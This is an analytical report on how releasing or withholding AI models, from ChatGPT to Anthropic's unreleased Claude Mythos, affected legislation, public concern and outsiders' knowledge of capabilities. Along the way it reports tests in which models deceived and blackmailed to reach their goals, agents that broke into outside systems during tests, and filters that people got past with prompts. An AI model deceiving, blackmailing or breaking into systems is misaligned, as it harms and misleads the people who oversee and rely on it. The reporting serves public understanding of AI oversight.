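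President Biden's change of mind about AI is the most often repeated story. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, bad AI poetry and a demonstration of voice cloning, and was impressed and alarmed. Reed said that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had added to Biden's worries.

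These accounts show that seeing a model at work can get a politician's attention, but they are weaker evidence that it changed anybody's position. Lieu understood software before he tried ChatGPT, and Blumenthal had already called his hearing when he played the recording. Reed was describing somebody else's reactions while promoting a new policy. The politicians also mostly saw models imitate voices, pictures and prose, but the US government soon wrote rules about the danger that future models would help people make weapons or break into computers.

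### Counting talk and laws

Congress heard from far more witnesses on AI after ChatGPT's release. In its annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the research institute Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023. The number was still 102 in 2025. The institute notes that this acceleration fits the arrival of generative AI tools in late 2022.

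Legislators have heard much more about AI since ChatGPT, and the mix of witnesses has changed. Industry's share rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the current one, and the share from nonprofits and others rose from 26% to 38%. The share of academics fell from 26% to 15%, and that of government officials from 35% to 10%.

Members of Congress also introduced more AI bills. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts 171 federal AI bills proposed in 2023 and 221 in 2024, nearly three times the number in 2022. Congress passed four of the 2024 bills. Across 75 countries and territories, the number of legislative sessions that mentioned AI rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

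American states did far more than Congress, passing 49 AI laws in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, which includes only laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence". The Consumer Federation of America, using a broader database, counted 219 laws in 2025 out of 1,065 active bills, so roughly four in five bills failed. Many of those that passed dealt with fake intimate images, election deepfakes or companion chatbots, harms that voters can recognise without technical knowledge.

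In the countries that Stanford HAI tracked, legislatures passed more AI laws in 2022 than in 2023, when they passed 30, or in 2024, when they passed 40. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so it can't explain the peak. Legislatures talked much more about AI after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been passing laws about it for years.

### The rules of 2023

The fastest official response came from Italy's data protection authority, which acted under existing law. On 31 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes and restored access four weeks later. The authority was reacting directly to a released product, but it learned little about what the model could do.

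The clearest example of a released model changing a statute is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a list of risky uses, such as sorting job applicants, with nothing on general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models to its version. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November, and negotiators reached a compromise in December. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

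ChatGPT probably deserves much, but not all, of the credit for how prominent those rules became. On 6 December 2022, only a week after ChatGPT's release, the EU's member states agreed on a text that mentioned general-purpose AI, which they had been negotiating for months. Perrigo (2023) reported in Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had argued to European officials during 2022, before it released ChatGPT, that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk.

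Even in this favourable case, the law moved slowly. A bill was already halfway through the European legislature when ChatGPT arrived, but the new duties did not apply until 32 months later, in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-5.

The United States moved faster by avoiding Congress. On 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an executive order that made companies report very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any released model was then known to have used. Because the order was not a law passed by Congress, President Trump could revoke it on his own, and he did so in January 2025.

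Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the same time, and other governments promised their own at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. These institutes may be the most lasting result of the year after ChatGPT's release. Governments wanted to test models themselves, partly to avoid being surprised by another release as they had been by ChatGPT.

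### How much was due to release?

No country can show what would have happened if nobody had released a model like ChatGPT. China comes closest, because OpenAI never offered ChatGPT there. Chinese regulators still published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July, well before Europe or the United States acted. By then, however, Chinese companies were launching their own chatbots, and news of ChatGPT had reached the country. China's response therefore shows only that a government can react to a model its citizens can't officially use.

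Other events in the same months could each have raised concern about AI even if ordinary people had not used a chatbot. In March 2023 thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Company executives were also touring capitals to meet heads of government.

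These events depended partly on public release, however. The March letter used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, as its benchmark. Executives could get meetings with prime ministers partly because their product was widely known. Without ChatGPT, the letters would probably have reached a much smaller audience.

GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, is a better comparison. OpenAI began selling developers access to it in 2020 and dropped the waiting list in 2021. It could already write passable essays, but few legislators noticed. ChatGPT was a somewhat better model with a free, simple chat window, which seems to have made most of the political difference. This is decent evidence that politicians notice a consumer product more than a model that has limited access or takes technical skill to use.

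Most likely, ChatGPT brought political attention to AI forward, perhaps by a year or more, and experts, companies and existing bills then determined the policy response. This supports the first half of Altman's argument, that people start paying attention when they encounter AI, but gives less support to the idea that they learn enough from it to choose the right rules.

### Concern is not knowledge

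By 2026 concern about AI was widespread in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

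A person can tell AP-NORC pollsters that AI is developing too fast without knowing how fast it is developing or having good reasons to worry. Direct experience of AI can mislead people as well as inform them. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2025) found that one in five American adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient, a view few researchers held. ChatGPT, which talks fluently in the first person, may well have encouraged that belief.

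Few Americans had used the models at the centre of the 2026 debate. In February, 44% had used ChatGPT but only 6% had used Claude, according to The Next Web. Anthropic later alarmed governments by announcing Claude Mythos without releasing it to the public.

The alarm of September 2026 also began mostly with insiders. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, and a series of company disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. None of these warnings came from a customer trying a released model.

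### Worry without a law

In 2024 Congress came fairly close to acting. Senate leaders held a series of private AI Insight Forums in autumn 2023 and then published a roadmap for legislation. On 31 July the Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills with support from both parties (DLA Piper, 2024). Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) judged them unlikely to pass, because the summer recess and an election would leave little time. The House Science Committee approved nine more on 11 September, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024).

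Axios (2024) lists a Senate bill that would have established the US AI Safety Institute in law and another, the Take It Down Act, that requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. The institute's bill did not pass in 2024, but Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The harm of a fake nude of a classmate is easy for parents to understand, while few voters have an opinion about who should test frontier models for knowledge of viruses.

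In 2026 the pattern returned with far more alarm. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and accept outside audits. Senators with very different politics also had bills. John Kennedy proposed a kill switch, Bernie Sanders a ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley a safety law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none of the bills had a date for a vote.

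Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone the recess until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). The House instead left early and planned to return only after the November elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

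The one AI-related bill the House did pass before leaving would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a measure on AI's electricity costs as the only thing Congress could plausibly finish before the elections, and called it relatively toothless. Still, the bill fits the argument about experience, because voters had experienced AI through their power bills.

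Exit polls from the US midterms suggest the same. Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, it is unclear how many of those voters were thinking about what models can do. In a CBS exit poll on data centres alone, large majorities opposed having one built nearby.

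The bills stalled for reasons other than voters' ignorance. Legislators had plenty of warnings by September, but the president opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted, and had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" that month. He preferred voluntary measures, including an accord that company leaders signed with him on 29 September. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), he created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October under the director of national intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

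People who agree that AI is dangerous also disagree about who should regulate it. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft law on frontier models that would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that safety groups attacked it immediately. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. These groups helped slow the most ambitious bill on the subject because they thought the states would regulate AI better. They already knew as much about frontier models as anyone outside the companies, so more public experience with AI would not have settled the argument.

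The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chips and data centres. Any of the eleven bills that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and the Democrats are well short of the two thirds they would need to override him.

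A new majority will also inherit congressional committees with just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s, according to Lenhart (2026) in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*. She blames this for shallow investigations and for bills that lobbyists heavily influence or even write. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, did not include rebuilding committee staff in his published list of priorities.

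## What using a released model shows and what it hides

Congressional committees have too few staff to test AI models themselves, so they rely on other people to find out what the models can do. When a company releases a model, a great many people, most of them outside the company, start to learn what it can do.

### What outsiders find out after a release

According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), once customers have a model, users report problems, researchers analyse it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. If a company uses the model only internally, outsiders learn what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper add that companies often improve a product once its faults become public.

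Users matter mainly because there are millions of them, and they try things that no tester would think of. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a court brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Before the fine, and within days of the first press reports, another federal judge, Brantley Starr in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked what it wrote. OpenAI had warned users from the start that ChatGPT could get facts wrong, but this one embarrassing case seems to have influenced judges more than the warning did.

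Outsiders can also test released models systematically. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic tested 16 leading models, and all of them engaged in deception and blackmail when this helped them achieve their goals. Anthropic could include its rivals' models because those companies sell them.

The most closely watched outside measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a one-half chance of completing it. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt over a hundred self-contained tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then connects an AI model to tools, adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each of the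 real ones. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR then estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person.

People often misread a two-hour horizon to mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares the model with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would be slower than an experienced member of the team.

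On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about three and a half working days, although Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, described the same update in terms of a full working week.

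METR also found a limit when it gave models work with no checkable answer, such as designing new tests for AI. Its staff judged the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Legislators will have to consider how soon AI could take over AI research, and this limit is relevant because success in choosing a research direction is also hard to check. The limit may not last. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

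OpenAI had reported a similar weakness that week, based on tasks its own employees gave its models. METR's result is still useful because METR doesn't sell the models it grades.

METR, an outside tester, needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it skips some models because its capacity is limited. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. So even when METR starts measuring before a release, others usually can't see the estimate before the release. There has been at least one exception. In May 2026 METR published a measurement of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was still withholding from the public.

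### What safeguards hide

Outsiders mostly study a released model with its safeguards on. Kwon and Casper explain that staff inside the companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read private code, edit experimental code and launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do on the company's servers. Customers therefore don't see the answers the model refuses to give, or how much some of its abilities matter when it has that access.

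A refusal is also hard to interpret. If a senator's aide asks ChatGPT how to make a virus more contagious, it will decline whether or not it could have answered correctly, so the aide learns only that a filter exists. Someone who gets past the filter with a clever prompt learns how weak it is, but it would take a virologist, and perhaps a laboratory, to tell whether the answer was correct.

Safeguards hide some dangers better than others. Attackers and defenders need the same skill at finding flaws, so a programmer who checks her code with a released model gets a fair idea of how well it could hack, even if it won't write exploits. Biology has fewer everyday tasks that test the skills an attacker would need. A student who gets excellent help with genetics homework can't tell whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. Officials can judge that risk better if they get a version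 with fewer safeguards.

### One chat and ten thousand agents

Even if companies switched off every safeguard, most people would still see little of what a frontier model can do, because they don't ask much of it.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to Navier–Stokes, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can ever reach infinite speed. OpenAI's proof, which a computer checked, shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that equals about a hundred years of non-stop work by a single agent.

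The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the run is weaker evidence that agents can come up with a new approach, but still strong evidence of how far they can develop one.

Someone who asks a chatbot one question about fluid dynamics and gets a decent paragraph back in ten seconds has no reason to suspect that the model can do much more. Even heavy users see much less than the companies do. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a 36-hour research run inside a laboratory with a $200-a-month subscription used to its limit over the same 36 hours. The laboratory run used about 31 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, while the subscriber could use about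 3 million. At list prices, the laboratory's tokens were worth about $1,250 and the subscriber's about $125.

*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August. That is about seven times what the subscriber could use, by Parekh's figures. Most people pay nothing, and free users usually get fewer messages and often a weaker model.

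*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who puts the companies' advantage in computing power at something like 10,000 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) His estimate is a loose guess, but it is compatible with Parekh's tenfold figure, because that figure covers a single run and a company can do many runs at once.

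Money can remove this limit, though it can't remove safeguards. Anyone with a large enough budget can run thousands of agents on a released model, but nobody outside the company can do so on a withheld one. If each of OpenAI's 10,000 agents had used tokens as fast as Parekh's laboratory run did, 88 hours would have cost about $30 million at list prices. This figure is rough, since the agents may have used far more or far fewer tokens. Few universities could pay anything like it, and no legislator's office could, so people mostly hear about the most impressive feats when a company announces them.

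### What customers can't see of AI research

Customers also learn little about what a company does with its own model. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, wrote two days after Astra's release began that the model had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. He said it had raised productivity so much that his team moved some plans up by six months.

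Liberty, who quotes Sottiaux, also reports OpenAI's own measurement that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", an AI that can do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with a person steering it when necessary. An Astra customer could check whether the model can do that kind of task, but she couldn't find out how many such tasks OpenAI was giving it or whether OpenAI's research had sped up as a result.

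Release would at least let outsiders test some claims about productivity. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic seemed to claim that Mythos had made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it was unclear what the company meant, and that there was almost no public information about the survey behind the claim. If Anthropic had released Mythos, somebody could have given it to a random half of a group of programmers, as Noy and Zhang did with ChatGPT and writers. That experiment would have shown whether a fourfold gain was plausible, though it would not have measured Anthropic's own speed-up, because its staff have colleagues, code and computing power that other programmers lack.

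People who rely on public tests can overestimate AI as well as underestimate it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that people had extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how well the same models do employees' real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own tasks and 41 times as long as Google's.

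Some of this difference may come from the tasks. Naam discusses the objection that employees sometimes give a model impossible work, which would lower its success rate regardless of its ability. But that probably doesn't explain the whole 33-fold difference. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. A legislator would be seriously mistaken to take a 27-hour horizon to mean that AI can replace 27 hours of an engineer's ordinary work.

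Naam's evidence also came from the companies, not from people using their products. He criticises Anthropic for publishing less of it than OpenAI does.

### How much the delay hides

METR's trend can be used to estimate how much capability the public can't see before a release. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company's internal model is *t* months ahead of its public one, the internal model's time horizon is 2^(t/3.6) times as long as the public model's.

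| Internal model's lead | Factor if horizons double every 3.6 months | Internal horizon if the public one is 27 hours | Factor if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 33 hours | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 58 hours | 1.5 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 153 hours | 2.4 |

With a four-month lead, the public would have a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about three and a half days, and the company would have one that succeeds as often on tasks that take about a week and a half. With a nine-month lead, the company's model would succeed half the time on tasks that take nearly a month.

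The last column uses the doubling time that AI Frontiers cited in August 2025. It quantifies Patel's point that the same delay hides more as progress speeds up. A four-month delay in releasing a model hid a factor of about 1.5 in 2025 and hides a factor of about 2.2 now.

The calculation depends on some large assumptions. It treats the internal model as equal to whatever the public will have *t* months from now, which assumes that internal models improve along the same curve as public ones and that the curve continues. It also assumes that the company hiding the internal model is the one with the 27-hour public model.

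METR's own numbers only roughly fit the 3.6-month doubling time. The best public horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is a little under five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The difference could come from the harder tasks in the new set or from a recent speed-up. At 4.2 months per doubling, a four-month lead implies a horizon of about 52 hours instead of 58, a small difference.

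The 27-hour figure is much less certain than the trend. METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous set of tasks. A single measurement can mislead even a specialist. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best models would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says a spring estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 convinced her that this was much too conservative. That estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In November the best figure was 27 hours, close to her January guess, though on a different set of tasks.

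METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes much of the uncertainty in time horizon estimates to the choice of tasks, which can often move an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. It also found that fitting a different but reasonable curve could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

An outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong in late November. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the four-month case, the factor of 2.2 is therefore fairly reliable, but the internal horizon of 58 hours could be anywhere from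 about 25 to 134 hours.

ErnestScribbler also points out that if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too. Only METR has the data to test for this bias.

The most doubtful assumption is that internal models follow the public trend. Anthropic scores its models on AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Up to early 2026, its best models gained about 13.6 points a year. That spring, Claude Opus 4.7, which customers could use, scored about 1 point above that trend, well within the normal error, while Mythos Preview, which they couldn't use, scored about 5.8 points above it. These figures come from a statement by Anthropic that a reader quoted in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

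At the old pace, a gain of 5.8 points would take about five months. By the article's estimate, Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Anyone who judged Anthropic only by the models it sold that spring would have seen nothing unusual.

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that a sceptic looking only at the public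 models could say that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise normal, but he thinks this explanation fails once the internal models are included.

The speed-up is less clear in other data. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's time horizons for public models have also been doubling faster than they did in 2025, so people who followed them would have noticed some acceleration without access to internal models. If internal progress has outrun public progress, though, the table above understates the gap.

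One published estimate of the actual gap between internal and public models covers Anthropic. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic's models to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 AECI points. Brinton wants companies to use only publicly released models for their own research, much as Patel does.

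That is about four and a half months of progress at Anthropic's old pace, or a little over two months at 1.9 times that pace. Putting two and a third months into the time-horizon formula gives a factor of about 1.6, or an internal horizon of roughly 42 hours compared with 27. This conversion mixes two different scales, so it is only a rough check, but it suggests that four months is a little high as an estimate of Anthropic's typical lead in 2026 and one month is too low.

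Brinton's average probably understates how far behind outsiders were at the worst moments, such as the months when Anthropic had Mythos and its customers didn't. He also uses the dates when most Anthropic employees could use each model, which leaves out any earlier period when only a small team had it. To do the same calculation for OpenAI, outsiders would need OpenAI to give them comparable scores for its internal models and the dates its staff got them.

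## Capabilities made public without releasing the model

Companies sometimes tell the public what a model can do without letting the public use it. The most important case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but declined to sell. If officials and voters learned what they needed from that announcement, the democratic argument for release is much weaker, because a company could inform people while keeping a dangerous model away from criminals.

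### How the public heard about Mythos

Anthropic could tell early in training that Mythos would probably be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving an early version to its staff. It wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. Mythos passed, and widespread internal use began on 24 February.

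For about a month, outsiders had no good reason to think that Anthropic had a model much stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable one in its latest risk report. They first learned of Mythos in March, when a draft blog post about it leaked. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak to human error at Anthropic and a misconfigured content management system. The draft warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

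On 7 April, 42 days after its staff got access to Mythos, Anthropic announced the model and published a system card of more than 240 pages. It was the company's first system card for a model that it wasn't putting on general sale. Anthropic said it was holding Mythos back mainly because of the model's hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. The company added that its safety policy had not required it to hold the model back.

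The card covers much more than hacking. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but it was less confident than with any earlier model that Mythos wasn't greatly speeding up the company's AI research. To convey what Mythos is like to use, Anthropic also added an "Impressions" section of outputs that employees had found striking, revealing or amusing. These give readers some feel for the model, but they may not be typical because employees chose them.

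Outsiders learned least about what Anthropic was doing with Mythos. The company wrote in a separate risk report that staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and other work in which the model acts by itself, but this doesn't help anyone estimate how much faster its research was going.

### Project Glasswing

Some outsiders got to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, a limited-access programme for organisations that look after important software, which Anthropic launched on the day of the announcement. They may use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic named eleven other organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 others. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

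At first, outsiders could check only a small part of what Anthropic said Mythos had found. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that 99% of the "thousands" of serious flaws were still unpatched, and that Anthropic had not reported how many it had validated. One of the patched flaws was a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD that answered ordinary internet connections. Because OpenBSD's maintainers had patched the bug, any programmer could confirm from the fix that the flaw was real.

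Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic said that verifying, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, software maintainers and the US government, it offered access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

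Anthropic also began to keep a public ledger of flaws that AI had found. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the flaws in that count therefore had fixes. Outsiders could calculate this unflattering figure only because Anthropic had published entries specific enough to count.

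Security teams learned a lot about Mythos through Glasswing, but the project did much less to inform democratic debate. The launch partners included no legislature, newspaper or consumer group, and citizens mostly heard about the results through Anthropic's own updates.

### What a government could check

The British government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the institute had run the same hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models. It published its results within a week of the announcement.

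The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other kind simulates an attack on a whole network. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to fully taking it over. The institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

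Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so we can't infer much from the failure about how well it could attack the equipment itself. Neither simulation had people defending the network or penalized the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

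Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But Mythos was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money would probably do better.

This is about as good as a public account of an unreleased model gets. A legislator's aide can read it in ten minutes and get numbers, a description of the tests and the main reasons to doubt the results. She can't repeat the tests, so she has to trust the institute, though not Anthropic.

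### The official reaction

The US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and other countries' central banks met with banks to discuss the announcement. In June President Trump followed with an executive order on AI, under which the government began to vet some models before release.

Governments had reacted much more slowly to ChatGPT, taking at least four months. One reason for the difference is that by 2026 Britain had an institute whose job was to test such claims. Another is that Anthropic's warning was specific. A bank supervisor who hears that a model can break into weakly defended networks knows which companies to call and has the authority to question them, while it is much less clear whom to call about a chatbot that writes fluent essays.

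Some officials in these meetings could verify more than others. British authorities could ask their own institute. American officials could at least ask JPMorganChase, which was using Mythos, and Anthropic had also given the model to outside testers, including government organisations. A central bank in another country probably had little to go on besides what Anthropic told it and the institute's web page.

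Voters learned that Anthropic had built a model it thought too dangerous to sell, but they could not test this claim themselves, and few had used the company's other models. Congress moved more slowly than regulators, as its stalled AI bills show.

The reaction to Mythos is strong evidence that executive officials can learn about a dangerous ability and respond to it without a public release. It is much weaker evidence that legislators and voters can do the same, because they had many reasons for alarm but few ways to evaluate them.

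### Was it hype?

Many people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, because announcing that a product is too powerful to sell brings a company attention that can help sell its other products. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, called Mythos "much-hyped" and thought it was still unclear whether it was the threat Anthropic described, since the AI Security Institute's evaluation could not show that it would succeed against well-defended systems. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the same evaluation supported Anthropic's claims about how good Mythos was at finding flaws. Both readings were correct, because Anthropic's announcement had combined two claims. The tests supported the claim that Mythos was very good at hacking, but couldn't settle whether it endangered the world's important systems.

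In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, made a different objection, arguing that the newest models were following long-term trends and had not jumped ahead. For example, researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would reach 87% about a year later. Leading models then scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%, only a little above the forecast.

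This example is less reassuring than it sounds because scores can't go above 100%, so improvements look small near the top. Going from 80% to 93% cuts failures by about two-thirds, from 20% of the problems to 7%. The test also measures how well a model fixes bugs, while the worry about Mythos was that it could exploit them. On Anthropic's broader index of abilities, Mythos was well above the company's earlier trend.

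Later tests gave evidence against the sceptics. In mid-May the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before.

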